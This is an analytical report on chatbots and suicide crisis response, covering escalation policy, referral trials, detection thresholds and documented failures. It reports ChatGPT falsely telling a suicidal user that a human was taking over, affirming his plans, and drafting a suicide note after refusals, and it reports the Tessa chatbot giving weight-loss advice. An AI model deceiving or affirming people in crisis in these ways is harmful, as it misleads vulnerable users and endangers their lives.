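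Most of the 20,000 conversations involved no risk. The three failures occurred among about 790 flagged conversations, a number implied by the published failure rate of 0.38%. The true number of failures may be higher, because the psychologists did not review conversations that both the language model and the classifier had missed. Stamatis and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

They conclude that scripted tests greatly overstate how often Ash fails in real use. Their comparison cannot establish this, because they ran the scripted tests on Ash's language model alone, while real users also had the classifier and its banners. The two parts of the study also defined failure differently. The audit counted a conversation as a success if the person received crisis resources, even when Ash's reply was cold or unhelpful.

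An audit cannot show whether people do better with a chatbot than without one. That requires a trial, and trials of therapy chatbots usually test something else. Stamatis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which conversational AI reduced symptoms of depression and distress. Feeling less depressed after several weeks is a real benefit, but it does not show that a chatbot can keep someone safe in an immediate crisis. Results for a therapy chatbot such as Dartmouth College's Therabot would apply to crisis use only if the trial had enrolled people at acute risk and tracked what happened to them.

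### How many people tell ChatGPT

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

The number is uncertain because such conversations are rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of the users who were not at risk, and OpenAI did not correct for this, a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

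At the same time, OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards by an estimated 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not publish the rate, so readers cannot tell how many poor replies remained. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a perfect score would not mean that all of them approved of every reply.

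### People who would never call a crisis line

The main argument for letting chatbots talk with suicidal people is that they reach people whom crisis lines do not. Fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, and some avoid it because they fear the police will come. One in eight American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health support, according to a survey that Belli and colleagues cite. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide by giving a crisis line's number might cut off the only contact some of these people were willing to make.

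Chatbots clearly reach very large numbers of suicidal people, but it is less clear how many of them have nobody else. OpenAI's estimate includes people who are also seeing a therapist, talking to friends or calling crisis lines, and doesn't count each group separately.

Some people may also use a chatbot instead of seeking human help. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal people confide in a chatbot, of whom 800 would otherwise have told nobody and 200 would have contacted a crisis line. If the chatbot lowers the risk of a suicide attempt among the 800 but raises it among the 200, it prevents more attempts than it causes as long as the average increase in risk is less than four times the average reduction. If most people who confide in chatbots would otherwise tell nobody, even a modest benefit could be worth having.

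However, this assumes that the chatbot helps the 800. If it harms them on average, for instance by agreeing that their situation is hopeless, its wide reach makes matters worse. The scripted tests suggest that recent models do not often cause blatant harm in short conversations, but they provide much less evidence about long ones. Individual deaths after long conversations with chatbots have led to lawsuits and are a reason to take the possibility of harm seriously.

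The argument is stronger for giving chatbots the more limited role of "gatekeeper", a suggestion that Saltz and Leibowicz report. In suicide prevention, gatekeepers are ordinary people who learn to ask about suicide, persuade someone to accept help and refer them to it. The Koko trial supports the last two steps, because an automated message about common obstacles led more people to use crisis services within hours. A chatbot could do the same during a conversation if it made a specific referral and kept talking. Many of the models in *DistressBench*, and the one in Judd and colleagues' experiment, often failed to do so.

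How many people a chatbot reaches may also depend on what they expect it to do with what they tell it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Some people may confide in ChatGPT for that reason, and could stop if it began alerting others, including contacts they had chosen.

A company could test the gatekeeper role by randomly assigning users who show signs of risk to different kinds of referral, all of which clinicians consider safe. The chatbot might give one group the crisis line number straight away, but first ask another group what has stopped them from calling. With the users' consent, researchers could ask both groups a week later whether they had contacted anyone and how they were.

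## Referral, transfer and emergency dispatch

A program that recognizes a crisis still has to get the person to someone who can help. Crisis lines do this in a set order, starting with a question and, in rare cases, ending with an ambulance or the police. Automated systems can copy some of the steps, but many have no counselor or supervisor to hand the person over to.

### How a crisis line escalates

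The order for the American network comes from 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which was due for review in May 2026:

1. The counselor asks directly about suicide, including whether the person has already acted today.
2. If the answer raises concern, the counselor assesses the risk. A stated desire and intent to die, with the capability to follow through, can be enough to make it imminent.
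3. The two look for the least invasive step that would keep the person safe. This could be a safety plan, a relative who will stay with them, or a visit from a mobile crisis team of mental health workers.
4. The counselor can consult a supervisor, who must be available at all hours. A colleague of the same rank does not count.
5. If the person cannot or will not help to secure their own safety, or an attempt is already in progress, the counselor requests emergency dispatch with or without consent.
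6. Staff confirm that responders reached the person. A supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked.

The policy leaves much to judgment. Centers should "ideally" require a supervisor's approval before dispatch, so a center may let counselors decide alone. The accompanying guide also warns that it can be unclear whether an attempt is in progress. According to 988 Lifeline, a person may have taken a step toward suicide while there is still time to talk, and counselors must use that time. Software that called for help at any mention of action would skip this conversation.

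Mobile crisis teams are the main alternative to the police. In one state described by NRI (2025), a research institute that studies state mental health services, the crisis center resolved 78% of contacts alone and needed a mobile team for 21%. The teams resolved 72% of the crises they attended without more intensive services. Some areas have no mobile team, so counselors there have fewer alternatives to calling 911.

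### How often 988 sends emergency services

The administrator of 988 has long said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. In the figures Drapeau gives behind this claim, the local centers that reported data answered 1,968,317 calls between late 2019 and September 2023 and sent emergency services on 38,759 of them, or 2.0%. They recorded 16,779 of these dispatches as voluntary and 16,402 as involuntary. In the other 5,578, about one in seven, responders could not find the person.

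Involuntary dispatch followed about 0.8% of all calls and about 25% of calls from people at imminent risk. The second figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to call during a suicidal crisis. It is approximate because centers counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately. The number of centers reporting also fell from 92 to 20 over the period, and those that continued may differ from those that stopped.

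Recent figures are less detailed. The Minnesota Department of Health reports that fewer than 1% of the state's 988 contacts needed 911, compared with a national average of less than 2%. If the older rates still applied, the roughly 414,000 calls that counselors answered in September 2025 would have led to about 8,000 dispatches, some 3,500 of them involuntary.

The published figures do not show how often the responders were police. CBS News reports that the federal government plans to have states count the contacts that lead to a law enforcement dispatch.

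### Lives saved and harm done

The case for dispatch is strongest when an attempt is under way. Researchers who monitored calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 made during an attempt. Counselors sent help in six and took no steps to start a rescue in ten, and eight callers changed their minds. According to Drapeau, this record led the Lifeline to write its first rules on imminent risk.

Practice had changed by 2012, when Gould and colleagues studied 491 imminent-risk calls to eight Lifeline centers. The centers sent emergency services in 77% of the 99 calls that involved an attempt in progress. In 39% of all 491 calls, counselors reduced the risk enough to make a rescue unnecessary. These studies record what counselors did, but neither shows how many callers would have died without a dispatch, because researchers could not randomly withhold ambulances.

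The evidence of harm comes mostly from people who have been through it. *The Problem with 988*, a 2024 report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues for the trans peer-support line Trans Lifeline, draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had experienced mental health crises. It describes police violence, forced hospitalization and lasting psychological harm after unwanted interventions, with greater danger for Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people. Some people had to pay for repairs after police broke down a door. The report calls for an end to all non-consensual intervention and for crisis lines to stop cooperating with police.

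This is good evidence that such harms occur, but it cannot show how often they follow a dispatch. Trans Lifeline also has a stake, since it opposes non-consensual intervention and lines outside the 988 network cannot receive 988 funding. Still, the network is partly responsible for the missing data. Leigh and colleagues asked federal officials and 988's administrator for data on interventions and got little. Drapeau's paper has since reported dispatch counts, but not what happened to people afterwards.

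Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the December 2022 version of the rules dropped the term "active rescue" but worked in much the same way.

988's definition of "involuntary" dispatch covers both people who refuse help and people who are medically unable to agree to it. Taken literally, a ban on non-consensual dispatch would prevent a counselor from sending an ambulance to someone who had lost consciousness after an attempt, which would be very hard to defend. The case for sending police to someone who has not acted, and who says they do not want them, is much weaker because it rests on a prediction about the next few hours. Automated systems will usually have to rely on this kind of prediction alone.

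### Six ways to escalate

Automated systems have roughly six options, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Option | Who decides | What is known | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | The person | Many people do not call | Nothing further happens |
| Tailored referral | The person | Two trials with different results | The chatbot can suggest another service |
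| Live transfer | The person and the crisis line | Apparently untested with general-purpose chatbots | The person waits in a queue or leaves |
| Alert to a trusted contact | The person in advance, then the company | No published results | The alert goes unread |
| Human review | The company's staff | Can remove false alarms; effect on safety unknown | The flag waits |
| Police or ambulance | A reviewer or counselor, then a dispatcher | Used on about 2% of 988 calls; effect on deaths unknown | Responders may not find the person |

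Human review can serve as a check before any of the other steps. It is among the more intrusive steps because a stranger reads what the person wrote in private.

Most companies rely on the weakest options, and the models in *DistressBench* often left out even a suitable resource.

### What the Koko trial measured

The best evidence for a tailored referral is a trial on the peer-support app Koko, in which users' self-reported use of crisis services rose by 23% in relative terms. The original paper, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, appeared in 2019, though a later review misdates it to 2022.

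Koko randomly assigned users to two groups when they joined. Classifiers then identified 1,580 people whose posts signaled a crisis, with human moderators handling uncertain cases. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use the list, and 21.8% said "very likely". The others could choose a reason for their hesitation and read a short reply to it. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%) and that they did not want the police called (42.5%).

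Some hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41.3%) answered:

| | With the messages | Without them | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they had used a service, among those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | 23% |
| Same, counting everyone who didn't answer as a no | 20.5% | 16.1% | 27% (the paper gives 20%, which does not match its own percentages) |

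The increase was nine percentage points among those who answered and about four among everyone flagged. By the second figure, Koko would have to show the messages to about 23 people for one more to use a service. The 95% confidence interval for the 23% relative increase runs from 3% to 46%, so the true effect could be very small. Nobody checked whether people had contacted a service, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko.

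A Dutch trial inspired by this one measured clicks instead. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) studied visitors to the 113 Suicide Prevention website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of contacting the helpline. All gave a reason for their reluctance. Half then got a reply tailored to that reason, with quotes from counselors and a past help-seeker, and half got general advice.

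Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored reply clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The difference was not significant. People who got the tailored reply said they were more likely to make contact later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The helpline is anonymous, so it is unknown whether they did.

The two results may be compatible. In the Dutch trial both groups had to think about why they were reluctant, whereas in the Koko trial only the treatment group did. Being asked about their reluctance may matter more than the reply they receive. Koko's users may also have overstated what they had done. About a third of each Dutch group clicked a direct link at the end, while fewer than 10% of high-scoring visitors normally go on to the contact page. Trial volunteers are not typical visitors, but a chatbot developer could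 easily test whether a link that opens a chat works better than a number to dial.

One of Koko's replies told people who feared the police that police rescues happen in less than 1% of cases. That fits the rate of involuntary dispatch across all 988 calls, but many people reading the reply were in a suicidal crisis, and the rate for callers at imminent risk is about 25%. A more honest reply would explain when counselors send help without consent and how a caller can avoid it, such as by agreeing on a safety plan.

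### Staying until a counselor answers

In a warm handoff, the first helper stays until the next one has taken over. Crisis lines already do this in some cases. When someone calls about a relative, for example, 988 recommends a three-way call so the counselor can talk directly to the person at risk.

A chatbot could ask permission, open a chat with a crisis line and pass on a short summary that the person has approved. It would keep talking with the person until a counselor wrote the first message. The person wouldn't have to dial a number or explain everything again. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did this as of February 2026.

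The wait for a counselor is the weak point in a transfer. GAO reports that 988 passes unanswered calls to a national backup center after two minutes. About one call in ten still ends before a counselor answers. If the chatbot closed its conversation at transfer, some people would be left without support. The chatbot should also say plainly that no human has joined yet, since chatbots have reportedly told people in crisis that a human was taking over when none was.

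Transfers would also add to the load on crisis lines. If a fifth of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate were in the United States, and one in 20 of them accepted a transfer, 988 would get 12,000 more contacts a week. That is about 11% of the calls it received in a typical week of September 2025, and most centers are already short of staff.

Connecting a user to a crisis line has another advantage over reporting them, which is that the counselor can make a plan with the user directly. A company that calls about a user is a third party, and the user isn't on the line. In Drapeau's data for April to September 2021, 64% of dispatches after third-party calls were involuntary, among those where consent status was recorded, compared with about half for other callers.

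### Alerting someone the user trusts

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026. ChatGPT users can name someone in their settings, and ChatGPT alerts that person if it detects a serious safety risk. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, describes how hard the feature was to find.

The NPR reporter used ChatGPT but had never seen its Trusted Contact feature mentioned, and neither had her editor. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When the reporter asked the voice assistant about Trusted Contact, it first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. When she pressed further, it confirmed that the feature existed and had to be switched on in advance. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing about suicidal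 thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Adoption matters because the feature does nothing for anyone who has not set it up. Suppose that 10% of users at risk have named a contact, ChatGPT detects 80% of crises, and half of the contacts see the alert in time. Then 4% of all users at risk would have a contact who sees the alert in time (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50). Perfect detection would raise this to only 5%, while doubling the number of users with a contact would raise it to 8%.

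Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. People in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside wanted something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. But these people already had peer support. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

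An alert also puts a friend or parent in a counselor's position, possibly at 3 a.m. and without training. It should include instructions on what to do first and whom to call if they cannot reach the user. Letting users name a second contact and remove a contact quickly would also help, because a supportive partner may later become the cause of a crisis.

### Reviewers and police

A human reviewer can catch a false alarm before it reaches a relative or the police. On Koko, three moderators reviewed each uncertain post and returned a judgment in 77 seconds on average. When someone is acutely suicidal, counselors at the German text line krisenchat phone a round-the-clock on-call service of doctors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers, according to *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*.

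Staffing is harder at the scale of ChatGPT. If staff spent five minutes on each of 1.2 million users, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. A company therefore has to let software choose which cases a person sees, and reviewers won't learn of the crises the software misses. They can also only read, while a counselor can ask questions.

OpenAI's policy in August 2025 was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but the next month it announced an exception for teenagers. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. For adults, Trusted Contact adds a step that does not involve the police and requires the user's prior consent.

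Sending police to a chatbot user would be harder than sending them to a crisis line caller. The company may not know where the user is, and nobody would be talking to the user while officers were on their way. Crisis lines have working agreements with local 911 centers, but responders still fail to find about one person in seven.

### Threats to other people

Companies treat threats to others differently. Under the same August 2025 policy, OpenAI's reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. 988 Lifeline (2024) also allows counselors to contact emergency services if harm to others is imminent or in progress and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan.

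The difference is justified because a suicidal person can take part in a safety plan, and sending police may put them in more danger. The likely victims of an attack do not know about the threat, so they cannot protect themselves or consent to the risk of keeping it private.

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed that it had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for violent content and banned it in June 2025. The company had considered telling the police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. It later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones.

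The word "imminent" suits a crisis line, where a counselor is trying to get someone safely through the next few hours, much better than it suits a slowly developing threat. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent and still have missed a dangerous person. The ban also made nobody safer, and it meant the company could no longer see that person's conversations on that account.

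A report might not have prevented the shooting, depending on what the police already knew and what they could lawfully do. One case also cannot show where the threshold for reporting should be. If 1,000 accounts had looked equally worrying and one belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would have brought 999 other people to the attention of the police. Outsiders cannot judge this trade-off unless OpenAI publishes how many accounts it flags and reports. Whether a company has a legal duty to warn is a separate question.

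### Where to set the threshold

Take again the program that finds 90% of people at imminent risk and correctly leaves 90% of everyone else unflagged. With a stricter threshold, the same program might find 60% and correctly leave 99% unflagged. Over 10,000 contacts, 300 of them at imminent risk, the results would be:

| | Strict threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it finds | 180 | 270 |
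| People at risk whom it misses | 120 | 30 |
| False alarms | 97 | 970 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 22% |

The low threshold finds 90 more people at the price of 873 more false alarms, or almost ten for each additional person.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the flag sets off. Let B be the benefit of acting when someone is at risk and H the harm of acting when they are not. Acting does more good than harm on average when the probability of risk is above:

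H ÷ (H + B)

If a needless banner does 1% as much harm as a useful one does good, showing the banner is justified when a person's chance of being at risk is above about 1%. The threshold for a police visit is 25% if a needless visit does a third as much harm as a justified one does good. The average person flagged at the low setting has a 22% chance of being at risk, so a visit would not be justified. These ratios are value judgments, and people who have experienced a police visit may consider a needless one much more harmful than a company's lawyers would.

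Better prediction would ease the trade-off, but predictions so far have been poor. PLOS Medicine's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) summarizes an analysis of 53 studies and its conclusion that machine-learning algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for choosing whom to prioritize. A live conversation may hold better clues than the data in those studies, and newer models may make better use of them.

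The figures in the table also depend on people writing the same things whatever the consequences. If the low threshold leads a share h of people at risk to hide what they feel, the program will find only 270 × (1 − h) of them. At h = 1/3, it finds 180, the same number as with the strict threshold, but raises ten times as many false alarms. The people who hide their feelings also lose whatever help the conversation could have given them.

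Nobody has measured h. In the 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 40% of adults worried that using 988 would get them forced to go to the hospital and 23% that they would end up in jail, but such worries do not always change what people write. The Koko trial gives weak evidence that people in crisis do hold back. Among flagged users who told the app they were not in crisis and later answered its follow-up question, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service within hours.

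## Failures in real services

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free plug-in for Twitter (now X) and one of the first automated suicide alerts. The charity suspended it nine days later, partly because of fears that monitoring makes people hide their feelings.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar was a Twitter plug-in meant to give people a second chance to notice a friend's worrying post. A user signed up to monitor certain accounts. Radar searched those accounts' tweets for set keywords and phrases, then emailed the user any matches with a link to advice on offering support. According to Samaritans, nobody told the people who wrote the tweets or asked for their consent.

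People who used Twitter to talk about their mental health objected that Samaritans' Radar app would make them censor themselves. A bully could sign up and learn when a target was most vulnerable. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that others mocked the app's false positives, a predictable weakness of keyword lists. Samaritans had relied partly on a 2013 study that linked the rate of at-risk tweets to suicide rates. That link does not show that any particular tweet comes from someone in danger, or that alerting a follower would help.

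A privacy assessment that involved the people being monitored could have caught most of these problems before launch. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, told the BBC he believed Samaritans had released the app without an adequate assessment. The charity replied that it was neither a "data controller" nor a "data processor", the legal terms for organizations that decide how to use personal data or handle it for someone else. In a statement quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), it added that the tweets were public anyway. But Radar picked out the most vulnerable tweets, which readers might otherwise have scrolled past, and sent them to someone the writer might not trust.

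Samaritans apologized, closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

### Tessa

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit. They gave it only prewritten replies because they did not think AI was ready for these users. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would have refused.

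In March 2023 Liz Thompson, chief executive of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), told volunteers that it would close its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and begin to "pivot" to its chatbot, Tessa. Thompson later said that these were separate decisions. In May, Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa mentioned "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for details, gave her targets for losing weight and cutting calories. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

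TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's conversation, which began with a question any user might ask. In tests by Gizmodo, Tessa also failed to reply to "I hate my body".

The fixed script was the main safeguard, and the upgrade removed it. The researchers had tested a different program from the one NEDA was offering by 2023, so their results no longer applied. NEDA also had warnings. In October 2022 it forwarded screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating disorders charity to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this reply was prewritten, but a leader of the original team denied writing it. If Rauws is right, a fixed script can also contain bad advice. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, but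 Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

Both NEDA and Cass apologized. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but the tens of thousands of people who had contacted its helpline each year could no longer talk to anyone there.

### Koko

On the peer-support app Koko, a person describes a problem in a few sentences and an anonymous volunteer replies. For a few days in October 2022, volunteers could ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for a draft reply to send, edit or reject. They sent about 30,000 AI-assisted messages to roughly 4,000 people.

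Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the test on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that people had rated the messages more highly than those written by volunteers alone, and that response times had halved. But he added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ...". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users, and Edwards reported it that way in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*.

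Morris gave a different account in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, saying that the "people" were Morris and the Koko team, who found the messages sterile. Morris also said that users had learned about the bot when they joined and that each AI-assisted message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, Koko did not hide the AI, and the episode is much weaker evidence that users object to AI drafts once they know about them.

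People see a label on a reply only after they have asked for help, so the label does not amount to consent. Koko also promised "real people who truly get you" in its introduction on the chat platform Discord. Some users would probably have wanted to know about the automation beforehand. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis line if they knew it relied on automated technology.

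Koko did not consult an independent ethics board, which might have insisted on asking users first. Morris argued that the test would be exempt from consent rules because Koko did not plan to publish the results. After the criticism, Koko said that its clinical advisors would discuss ethics review for future work.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The dispute at Crisis Text Line was over what the service did with messages after conversations ended. *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022) describes the decisions from the viewpoint of a founding board member. The service first stored messages so that texters could resume a conversation and supervisors could review it. Later it used them to improve training and to rank the queue. Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say* reports that the service also let outside researchers study the messages,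 with an ethics committee and a way for texters to opt out. boyd considered these uses ethical because they could help other people in crisis.

Crisis Text Line's founder set up a for-profit company, Loris.ai, to teach businesses how to handle difficult conversations, and the crisis line kept a stake in it. Loris received messages from the crisis line with identifying details removed. It used them to develop software that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

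Crisis Text Line said that texters had consented because its automatic first reply linked to its terms of service, but boyd had never expected anyone in crisis to read them. The privacy group EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use of such messages was wrong however thoroughly the service had anonymized them. Removing names lowers the risk that someone will identify a texter, but it does not mean the texter agreed to support a customer service product.

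Crisis Text Line's board approved the data-sharing agreement with Loris when it should have stopped it. Board member danah boyd voted for it partly in the hope that better-trained people would reduce the need for crisis lines, and now regrets the vote. Crisis Text Line says that Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020, but it ended the agreement and asked Loris to delete the data only on January 31, 2022, days after Politico reported on the arrangement.

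A board cannot easily see what individual volunteers do. Some Crisis Text Line volunteers Neville interviewed used ChatGPT on their own initiative to look up advice. One had pasted in excerpts from real conversations, which sent texters' words to another company without their knowledge.

### Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

Suicide rarely has a single cause. A chat log can show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would have lived if it had written something else. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

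Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at age 29. She had not told her parents, her best friend or her therapist how much danger she was in. Months later, her friend found that Rottenberg had been confiding in ChatGPT. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the log of nearly 1,800 pages.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a woman used the chatbot mostly for tasks such as recipes and job applications. She had also given it a prompt popular on Reddit that told it to act as a therapist named Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it called her brave and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional, writing a safety plan and phoning 988. It is unclear whether she ever phoned 988.

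That reply would meet many of the criteria in a scripted test. But Reiley says that ChatGPT never assessed her daughter's risk. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, noted that it also failed to explore why the daughter would not tell her therapist. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for the daughter, but wrote it the third time she asked.

Reiley believes that her daughter would have opened up to other people without the chatbot. That is plausible but impossible to check, since her daughter was so ashamed of her illness that she might have told nobody. The family did not sue. OpenAI told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses, and pointed to its new Trusted Contact alerts.

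Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide in July 2025. For the CNN investigation *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his chats with ChatGPT from his last hours and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. When he first hinted at suicidal thoughts in June, ChatGPT mentioned 988 deep in a long, affirming message. In early July it told him, "i'm letting a human take over from here". When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it could not and that the message appeared automatically.

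On his last night, Shamblin discussed his plans openly with ChatGPT for more than four hours. It occasionally suggested that he could change his mind but mostly affirmed what he wrote. Near the end, it again told him that a human would take over. It then gave him a crisis line number for the first time that night, and praised him in its final message.

These messages appear in the logs. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore his family and "goaded" him (Lanier Law Firm, *Amended Complaint*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT had no way to bring in a human. ChatGPT's own answer in July supports this, although a chatbot can be wrong about how it works. The Partnership on AI's primer also supports it, because in early 2026 the organization still knew of no company offering such transfers.

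A false handover can be worse than none, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. In this case, the detector also reacted hours too late. Even then, the warning seems to have had no lasting effect on the model, which went back to affirming him. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case. By then it had updated ChatGPT to recognize distress better, expanded access to hotlines and begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

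The other two cases involve teenagers, and the main accounts come from lawsuits. IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of intense ChatGPT use. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. On the day the family sued, the company promised to improve how its models respond to distress, and it later added parental controls.

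Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that often imitate celebrities or fictional characters. His mother alleges that one of these chatbots helped drive him to suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots, and has since added safeguards for minors. In such lawsuits, each side tends to quote the messages that help its case, so court filings can't replace a full chat log.

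### A human counselor's mistakes

Human counselors can also miss a danger that someone has put in writing. *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement* (2023), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, examines a 75-minute text conversation from early 2021 between a counselor and a veteran in their 30s, who died by suicide minutes after the counselor's last message.

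The veteran had disclosed a plan and access to the means. Later the veteran admitted not having been "entirely honest" and described what expert reviewers took to be a suicide attempt during the conversation. The counselor did not ask about it. The counselor suggested moving away from the means but never confirmed that the veteran had done so. The veteran had also offered to let the counselor talk to a relative who was in the house, but the counselor did not accept. When the replies stopped, the counselor did not switch to a phone call.

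ChatGPT's six-step plan for Rottenberg had a similar gap. Both people received a sensible plan, but nobody made sure they could or would follow it.

As a safeguard against this, the Veterans Crisis Line had staff monitor a sample of conversations, but it had no process for monitoring people who answered contacts on overtime, as this counselor did. Nobody monitored any of the counselor's contacts for about three years, even though the counselor's regular job was monitoring other counselors. The line had also kept no copies of text conversations in more than ten years of offering them. Until the inspectors got the messages from the veteran's family, the line's leaders had only the counselor's notes, which made the safety plan look sound.

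The line did not begin a full analysis of what had gone wrong until the inspectors got involved, almost 11 months after the death. It has since made changes to keep text conversations and oversee overtime staff. By December 2025, VA OIG had closed all 14 of its recommendations as implemented. But in July 2024 the line withdrew its procedure for telling families about serious mistakes, according to GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025). The department agreed to work on a replacement.

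### Five kinds of failure

The cases fall into five groups, and several belong in more than one. Scope creep means using a system or its data for something beyond its original purpose, often without new tests or consent.

| Failure | Cases | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risk | Veterans Crisis Line; Rottenberg; Shamblin | Inspectors' findings; chat logs |
| Harmful reply | Tessa; Rottenberg; Shamblin; Raine and Setzer | Screenshots and chat logs; for Raine and Setzer, allegations |
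| False handover | Shamblin | Chat logs show the message; the family alleges that no human was available |
| Misuse of data | Loris; Samaritans Radar | The organizations' own accounts; whether it was misuse is an ethical judgment |
| Scope creep | Tessa's upgrade; Loris; ChatGPT as "Harry"; volunteers' use of ChatGPT | Chat logs, interviews and the organizations' own accounts |

Koko's case is closest to scope creep because the service promised replies from real people and then began sending replies partly written by software, though the fit is imperfect.

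Scope creep often came before the other failures. Tessa gave Maxwell dieting advice after Cass had changed how the chatbot worked, and Rottenberg had turned a general assistant into a therapist before she told it about her suicidal thoughts. A new use is therefore a good time to recheck a system, but the company has to notice it first. Cass knew about its own upgrade, but OpenAI would have had to detect the purpose of Rottenberg's prompt.

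### Why the cases do not give a rate

These failures became public largely by luck. Maxwell took screenshots, Rottenberg's friend asked to see a laptop, and Morris posted on Twitter. The inspectors found the veteran's case while looking into something else. Many similar failures have probably never become public. Successes are even harder to see, because the news seldom covers people who call a crisis line at a chatbot's suggestion and survive.

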